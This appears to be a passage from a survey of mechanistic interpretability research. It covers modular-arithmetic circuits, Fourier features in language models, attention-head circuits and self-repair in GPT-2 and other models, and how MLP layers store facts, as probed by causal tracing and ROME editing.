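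One result didn't fit. Although the network's attention was constant, the Clock formula described its logits better than the Pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 1 and 7 on the clock face, $w(a-b)$ is −180°, so the first factor equals +1. The extra term therefore favors the correct answer exactly where the Pizza logit is zero. With both terms, the logits depend much less on the distance between the numbers and look like those of a Clock.

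Zhong and colleagues had seen such compensating circles in Model A, but removing them after training lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. Their 99% fit for the Pizza formula came from isolating one circle at a time, which removes the other circles' contributions. So a network's logits can be as ambiguous as its embeddings. A network with circular embeddings and Clock-like logits may still be averaging in between.

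### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

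In a network, the neurons that share a frequency serve the same purpose as one remainder. If the modulus is 66, the response of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With a prime modulus such as 59, the response cannot repeat exactly in this way. The neurons of one frequency then favor a group of numbers that lie close together on their circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The correct answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores well at every frequency, though many wrong answers score well at one.

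This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, which the descriptions of single circles don't predict. McCracken and colleagues found roughly logarithmic growth in networks with constant attention, ordinary attention and no attention, for moduli up to several thousand. The natural logarithm of 59 is about 4.1, and most of Yip and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies.

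So far the two accounts are compatible, because Zhong and colleagues describe how a network combines two numbers on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues describe how it combines several circles to pick an answer. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the same features in very different ways. Which description is more useful depends on the question. The abstract algorithm predicts how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting that 1 and 7 will be a difficult pair requires knowing the circuit.

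A follow-up by an overlapping group contradicts the earlier work. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Zhong and colleagues' own Model B. They found that the inputs to the first-layer neurons for one frequency formed the same filled disc of midpoints as in Model A, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They think attention is too weak a nonlinearity to do the multiplication for all the neurons, though a few do respond to the product.

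In their own measurements of hundreds of trained networks, gradient symmetry differed strongly between networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention, although the two ranges overlapped. Perhaps networks with ordinary attention mostly average but also multiply a little. Zhong and colleagues had suggested that some networks were hybrids.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that pass the two embeddings to the MLP side by side instead of adding them. These networks keep the positions of $a$ and $b$ separate, so numbers opposite each other on the circle don't cancel out. Circular embeddings can therefore support at least two clearly different computations, however the dispute about the Clock is resolved.

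### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models also represent numbers with repeating patterns. Researchers detect these patterns, known as Fourier features, by splitting the embeddings into waves of different periods. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They also found these waves in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in a collection of text.

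A pattern that appears in a word count can't be good evidence that a model has learned to calculate, so Fu and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It scored about 0 on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same data, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger. The wave shows that the average embedding differs from one last digit to another, but if the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered, the groups overlap and the probe fails. Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies. The waves remained in the transformer's embeddings, but the probe's score fell to chance.

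Embeddings that pass the probe seem to help with arithmetic. The transformer trained on normal text later learned to add long numbers markedly faster than the one trained on scrambled numbers. But finding out whether a network uses a Fourier pattern requires intervening on the network. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports such an intervention in models trained on modular arithmetic in artificial languages. The models could still add when only the mean and five Fourier components of the MLP's activations were kept, and the test also showed that they needed those components.

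*Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. The paper concludes that the attention pattern selects the numbers to add, while the second layer's MLP and the matrices that determine what information attention moves carry out the addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle, as the Clock would, even though it represents the months on one.

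The researchers traced the calculation by swapping parts of the residual stream between prompts. Attention brings the month and the number of months to the last position. Replacing either one just before the MLP in layer 18 produced the answer that matched the replacement more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for replacing the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and information about the answer appeared in the month's place. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, perform the addition. The same neurons work on weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, with waves of periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12 or 7. The circle of months becomes detectable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

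Patching gave the most direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the residual stream from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across all the month questions, it produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never produced a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave different numbers even though both sums correspond to March, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

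The waves are probably not the whole mechanism, because the researchers had to amplify them to ten times their normal strength to steer the model's answers. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly, and the error arose in the later layers that turn the sum back into a month.

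## Attention heads and the choice of the right name

Attention patterns look easier to interpret than embeddings because each pattern gives every position a weight. In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether the heavily weighted words can be treated as the reasons for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly examined recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one attention layer near the output. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the prediction's sensitivity to that word averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network's weights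 made "waste" look decisive. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was", and the prediction stayed the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked them separately for each text without changing the rest of the network, whereas a real network computes its weights with parameters learned together with all the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

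Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets the score hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so attention contributed little there and these datasets couldn't settle the question. They then copied the weights of a trained network into a simpler one that processes each word separately. In recognizing diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler network scored 0.753 with the copied weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a network trained to weight the words differently, although on another medical task such weights did as well as the originals.

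So learned weights carry some information about which words matter, but they don't fully explain the prediction. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word by itself, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This may be because a recurrent layer mixes words together before attention is applied, so the weight on the position of "waste" isn't a weight on that word alone. Transformers have the same problem, because every attention layer after the first receives vectors that earlier layers have already changed. A head may also put a large weight on a token from which it moves almost no information (an attention sink).

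*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how such doubts led researchers to intervene on heads instead of only looking at their attention patterns. The best-known result is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### How GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary"

The right name to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is Mary. On sentences like this, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 attention heads in their circuit for this task into seven classes.

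| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
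| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | varies | a higher logit for "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

(The S stands for the subject, here John.)

The name movers write the answer, but they would also copy "John" if they attended to it. Wang and colleagues simulated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads determine which name gets copied. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' signal with one from sentences about three unrelated people, the name movers put more weight on the first "John" and less on "Mary". Even a complete description of a name mover as a head that finds and copies a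 name would therefore leave out how the model chooses the right one.

The signal that reaches the S-inhibition heads mostly identifies the name to ignore by its position in the sentence, rather than by the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing which name was repeated, but not where, produced less than 8% of that fall.

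If this account is right, the model should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that each name appeared twice. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, that figure was only 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover.

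With the other 118 heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. All the MLP layers were still running, so the 87% measures 26 heads plus every MLP. The score was also a poor guide to which heads belong in the circuit. A smaller version came within 0.1 of the full model, which made it the better circuit by faithfulness alone, even though it left out the two negative name movers, which strongly affect the answer, and the eight backup name movers, which can take over the name movers' job.

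Wang and colleagues found gaps in both versions of the circuit with a stricter test, which compares how the circuit and the full model respond to the same knockouts. For some sets of heads, the circuit's logit difference and the model's were as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original value. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

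### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun copying "Mary". Of the eight heads they selected as backups, four behaved much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation, and the other four behaved in more varied ways, such as attending equally to both names.

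They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation.

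McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much every attention and MLP layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured all the direct effects again. In most layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

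"The Hydra Effect" describes two ways a language model compensates when an attention layer is ablated. First, a later attention layer can contribute more than before, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was ablated. This is the Hydra effect, named after the monster that grows new heads. Second, late MLP layers normally push the top answer's logit down, and they pushed less when the attention layer that had raised it was gone. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In early layers most of the response came from attention, but at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs, so someone who looked for backups only among attention heads would have missed most of the compensation there.

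The earlier work ablated whole layers and used only one kind of prompt, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They tested several families of models, using a million tokens for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

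Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, which is surprising because no attention or MLP layer comes after them, only the final normalization.

A head with a large direct effect usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components that favor the same answer, so removing it shortens the residual stream. Normalization then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before ablation and $S'$ the divisor after, a last-layer head changes the logit by

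$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term can be substantial even when $S/S'$ is only 1.02, because it multiplies the whole logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

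Neurons also help compensate for an ablated head. After one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron in the final MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of the head's direct effect. Many such neurons had been reducing support for the answer and did so less after the ablation. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

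### How ablation understates a head

A made-up example shows how these responses combine. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for "Mary". A later component subtracts 0.6 in response, and a backup head adds nothing unless the first head is ablated. The rest of the model adds 10. Ablating the first head also shrinks the normalization divisor by about 2%, which multiplies the final sum by 1.02.

| Contribution to the logit for "Mary" | Head working | Head ablated |
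|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suppressing component | −0.6 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the model | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Sum | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| After the change in normalization | 11.4 | 11.12 |

Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.28, which is the head's total effect. Its direct effect is to add 2 to the logit, about seven times as much, so it is a mistake to use one effect as a measure of the other. A neurologist faces a similar difficulty when a patient recovers after a brain lesion.

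Rushing and Nanda think this is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stay near the top of the list even when their scores are heavily reduced. The risk is greater for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers. They recommend measuring effects along particular paths, holding normalization fixed, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most.

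They also doubt that "backup" is the right name for the backup heads, because some of these heads move names during normal operation on more varied text. One possible explanation is that each layer corrects whatever errors remain in the residual stream, so a later head does nothing if an earlier one has already made the correction. Self-repair would then be a side effect of normal processing, but this can't be the full explanation, because previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way.

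### The best-explained head

The negative name movers looked odd in the name task because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident in one answer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function.

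Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In the name task, the name movers predict a name that has already appeared, so the head suppresses it. The head does the same when the repeated word is "Adobe" or "cocaine".

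McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this description against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting the token, the head's strongest match is that same token. Even this analysis of a single head had to include an MLP, because they used the output of the first MLP layer in place of the raw embeddings.

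To find out how much of the head's behavior the description covers, they stripped out everything else. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They kept even this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and used averages for the others. They then compared two distances from the intact model's predictions, one for this stripped-down head ($D_{\text{strip}}$) and one for a model in which the head's direct contribution was replaced by its average ($D_{\text{ablate}}$):

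$$\text{effect explained} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{strip}}}{D_{\text{ablate}}} = 76.9\%.$$

On the 1% of tokens where the head matters most, the figure was 88.1%.

This is strong evidence that studying one head can be informative. The description holds across ordinary text, and it corrected a label that had come from a narrow task. But 76.9% is a share of one head's direct effect, which is a small part of what GPT-2 does. The description also takes the predictions of earlier components as given, so nobody can use the rule "suppress a word that the model is about to repeat" to predict what the head will do without knowing what the rest of the model is about to repeat. Nor does it explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

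The same rule explains part of self-repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of later heads' self-repair in the name task to these two. The two also compensate for each other, because the later head can suppress a prediction that the earlier one did not. The backup heads work differently, and the researchers could only partly explain what triggers them.

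### What heads do outside the task

By 2026, researchers routinely checked a head's behavior on a wide range of text before naming it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. A user picks a head, looks through examples of its attention patterns, and then breaks individual attention scores down into features. These features are directions in the model's activations that a separate program has linked to concepts. Luger and colleagues used the tool on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5.

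Earlier work had identified one of these heads as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text, but the head has three unrelated functions. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the first, because the model reads "1776" as "1" and "776". The description of the third function was still slightly wrong. When Luger and colleagues tried every year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

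Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, this turned out to be one case of something broader, which the researchers describe as finding the content that the model is about to mention. They think this may be a single behavior but don't have a description precise enough to test.

A third head shows the problem from 2019 again. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The attention pattern correctly showed which position the head attended to, but it didn't explain why, because the word there was irrelevant. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into that position, and the third head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong with it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to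 0.08.

### One computation in several heads

All these studies treat the head as the unit to be explained. A head with three jobs already fits that assumption poorly, and Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) argue in *Beyond Components* that the name movers also combine several functions. They split each head's matrices into independent directions and found that only a few of these directions mattered for the name task. A single computation may also be spread across several heads.

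Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for units without assuming that they follow the boundaries between heads. They took a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and expressed each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each respond to one direction in the input and write to one direction in the output. A piece of a query or key matrix can cover every head in the layer, because the model stores the heads' matrices side by side.

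There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so they trained the pieces to meet several conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. It must also be possible to remove any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need without changing the output much. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the most damaging combination it can find, which is why they call the method adversarial parameter decomposition. Removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be too weak a test, because two pieces that cancel each other out can be removed together without changing the output. Removing only one of them does change it, so the method has to count both as in use.

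Most of the query and key pieces in the layer they studied had some weight in every head. This alone is weak evidence, since a piece could have weights in a head and do nothing there. They therefore examined particular behaviors.

The clearest example is attention to the previous token. Head 1 in this layer puts about 60% of its attention there, so researchers would usually label it a previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behavior to one query piece and one key piece, both in use at nearly every position. In several heads at once, the two pieces interact strongly when the tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when the tokens are far apart.

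When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had been attending to them. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference. Ablating head 1 instead would remove the largest part of the behavior but leave the rest in the neighboring heads. The heads appear to read mostly different information from the previous token rather than duplicate one another, perhaps because a single head can carry only a limited amount, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe the evidence for this difference as weak.

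The same query piece also interacts with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair directs attention to the ends of earlier phrases and sentences, and it too is spread across several heads, including head 1. Ablating the query piece would therefore disturb both behaviors, so the unit that best matches each behavior is a pair of pieces. Another pair, which links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", is less widely spread, sitting mostly in one head with a smaller share in a second.

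It is still unclear how common this is in large models. Luger and colleagues, writing within weeks of Bushnaq and colleagues, suspected that some computations are spread over several heads but knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model. They were looking for a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The previous-token example doesn't quite qualify, because the behavior is easy to see in head 1. It does show that a correct label for one head can obscure the fact that neighboring heads contribute to the same behavior.

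## MLP layers and the storage of facts

The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" doesn't contain the answer, so a model that continues it with "Seattle" must get the name from its weights. Researchers have mostly looked for such facts in the MLP layers, which typically hold more parameters than the attention heads. Freezing these layers impaired memorization most in Dong and colleagues' experiments, though that doesn't show that a finished model stores a particular fact in a particular MLP layer. Someone who knew which layer stored a fact might be able to correct or delete it there.

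### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) compared MLP layers to a lookup table in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). They called a neuron's input weights its key and its output vector its value. (Attention heads have keys and values too, but those are different things.) For neurons without a gate, the layer's output is

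$$m=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector the layer reads, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron $i$, and $f$ is the neuron's nonlinear function. The better a key matches $x$, the more of its value the layer adds to the residual stream.

Geva and colleagues found that people could recognize patterns, such as a shared last word or topic, in the texts that most strongly activated a key. In the upper layers, the value paired with a key often favored words that tend to follow such texts. But many keys matched at once, so the layer's output was a blend of many entries, and the word it favored usually differed from the word any single neuron favored.

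In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks. To score a neuron, they raised its activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

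The neurons influence the answer, but most of its probability remains without them. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether these neurons store facts. The same procedure also picked out neurons for grammatical patterns, and changing the neurons it found usually shifted probabilities without changing the model's top answer. The procedure finds neurons that make a certain word more likely, and a neuron can do that without storing a fact.

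### Tracing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. The researcher corrupts the model's representation of the subject, then looks for the original activations that restore the correct answer when patched back in. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on a prompt about the Space Needle in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

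The first run uses the normal prompt. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves the output of every MLP layer at every token. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which spans four tokens, the last of them "le". The noise obscures the subject of the sentence, and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third run, the researcher adds the same noise but, at a single token, replaces the outputs of several adjacent MLP layers (ten in this example) with the saved ones. If the probability recovers, those outputs carried information about Seattle. Repeating this for every token and every group of layers maps where restoration helps.

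The effect is easiest to compare between facts as a fraction of the lost probability:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If restoring some group of layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.399 ÷ 0.922, or about 0.43.

Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that the MLP layers with the largest effects were early-to-middle ones, at the last token of the subject. Attention layers could also have large effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers recall the fact when the model has processed the whole subject, and they based an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this idea.

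ROME treats an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ as the lookup table. Let $k$ be the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject, so that the layer outputs $Wk$. ROME first searches for an output $v^*$ that would make the model give a new answer, say "Paris" instead of "Seattle". It then replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k=v^*$, so the layer returns the new output for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarizes the activations that ordinary text produces, and it steers the change away from the directions of other subjects' activations. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, the layer returns the same output as before for any subject whose activations are at right angles to $k$.

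At layer 6 of GPT-J, the default choice and part of the region that tracing pointed to, ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues found that ROME also scored above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Since edits worked at nearly every layer tested, success at layer 6 is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

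The same problem affects claims about attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), well-optimized edits to randomly chosen heads changed a model's behavior about as effectively as edits to heads that a localization method had selected.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether tracing predicts where edits work, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the size of a fact's tracing effect and how fully an edit succeeded was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, the correlation should have been positive.

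They then used regressions to compare tracing with a much cruder guide, the layer number. Each data point is one fact edited at one layer. Write $y$ for the success of the edit and $t$ for that fact's tracing effect at layer $\ell$. The three regressions are

$$y=\alpha_\ell+\varepsilon,\qquad y=\alpha+\beta t+\varepsilon,\qquad y=\alpha_\ell+\beta_\ell t+\varepsilon.$$

Three statistical models predict editing success. The first uses only the layer being edited, giving each layer its own average. The second uses only the tracing effect. The third uses both and lets the influence of tracing differ from layer to layer. For ROME, the first explains 94.7% of the variance in success, the second 1.6%, and the third 94.8%. Adding the tracing effect to a model that already uses the layer therefore raises the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points.

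ROME may be a weak test case because it nearly always succeeds except in the last layer. Most of the variance is probably the gap between that layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, for which the layer number explained much less of the variance, 58.5% on average over all the combinations. This left tracing much more to explain, but it never explained more than a further 3.2%.

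The other goals were meant to bring editing closer to tracing. The table uses the paper's example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose correct continuation is "Spain".

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | normal | make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | normal | bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
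| Fact Erasure | normal | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | normal | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | noise added to the subject | make "Spain" more likely |

Tracing was also nearly useless for Fact Erasure, which is surprising because knowing where a fact is stored would seem to help most with deleting it.

Only Fact Forcing showed a clearer relation. When the edit fine-tuned one layer or five adjacent layers, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The noise must be the reason, because changing the target word, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference. Fact Forcing has hardly any practical use, since it trains a model to state a fact about a subject it can't recognize. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

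The result held on a second dataset, in the smaller model GPT-2 XL, with a localization method that sets activations to zero, and for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. All these tests used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Why tracing and editing come apart

Hase and colleagues think that a change in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

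They also suggest that tracing and editing serve different purposes. Tracing identifies which activations carry the fact during a run, while an editor wants to know where changing the weights gives the most control over the answer. In the additive toy network from the first section, the two signals were 6 and 4, so the first contributed more of the output, but raising either one could bring the output to 20. If this explanation is right, Hase and colleagues' result does not undermine tracing as a description. Tracing has even helped editors by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

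The layer that tracing identifies for a fact may change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Rewording also moved "Seattle" from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, and the third Eiffel Tower prompt asks for the city less directly than the others. Still, if rephrasing a prompt can move the result by eight layers, tracing can't reliably identify which single layer to edit.

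### What attention contributes

Tracing also detects only some parts of recall. The noise hides only the subject, so the words "is in the city of" are intact in every run. As in other patching experiments, components that respond only to these shared words will hardly show up.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models use both the subject and the relation in a prompt. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and checked when this made the answer worse. In their account, early MLP layers first add many of the model's associations with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. For the Space Needle, these might include Seattle, towers and tourism. Attention carries information about the relation ("is in the city of") to the last position in the prompt.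 In later layers, attention heads then extract from the subject's vector the attribute that fits the relation.

On this account, the MLP layers supply "Seattle" along with much else, and the attention heads play a large part in why the model outputs "Seattle" rather than "tower". The account also fits the tracing results, because noise on the subject would prevent the enrichment, and restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token would bring it back.

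Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the extraction is also spread across several components. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and promote words connected with the Colosseum, whether or not they are countries. Other heads respond mainly to the relation and promote countries in general. Some heads combine the two, and MLP layers also contribute. Several of these contributions promote Italy, so none of them has to identify it alone.

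With made-up numbers and only three possible answers, the first two kinds of head would combine like this:

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that respond to the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

After the softmax, Italy has a probability of about 79%. With only one of the two kinds of head, it would be tied for first at about 47%. Someone who studied only the first kind would find that those heads favor Rome as much as Italy, and might not recognize them as part of the mechanism for naming countries.

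Researchers disagree about what MLP layers do in factual recall. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe heads that pass on the topic of the prompt and MLP layers that then strengthen or weaken the heads' contributions and redirect the residual stream toward the answer. In that account the MLPs act after attention, whereas Geva, Bastings and colleagues emphasize the MLPs that act before it. Both accounts could be true of different layers, and in either case the MLP layers cannot produce an answer without the heads.

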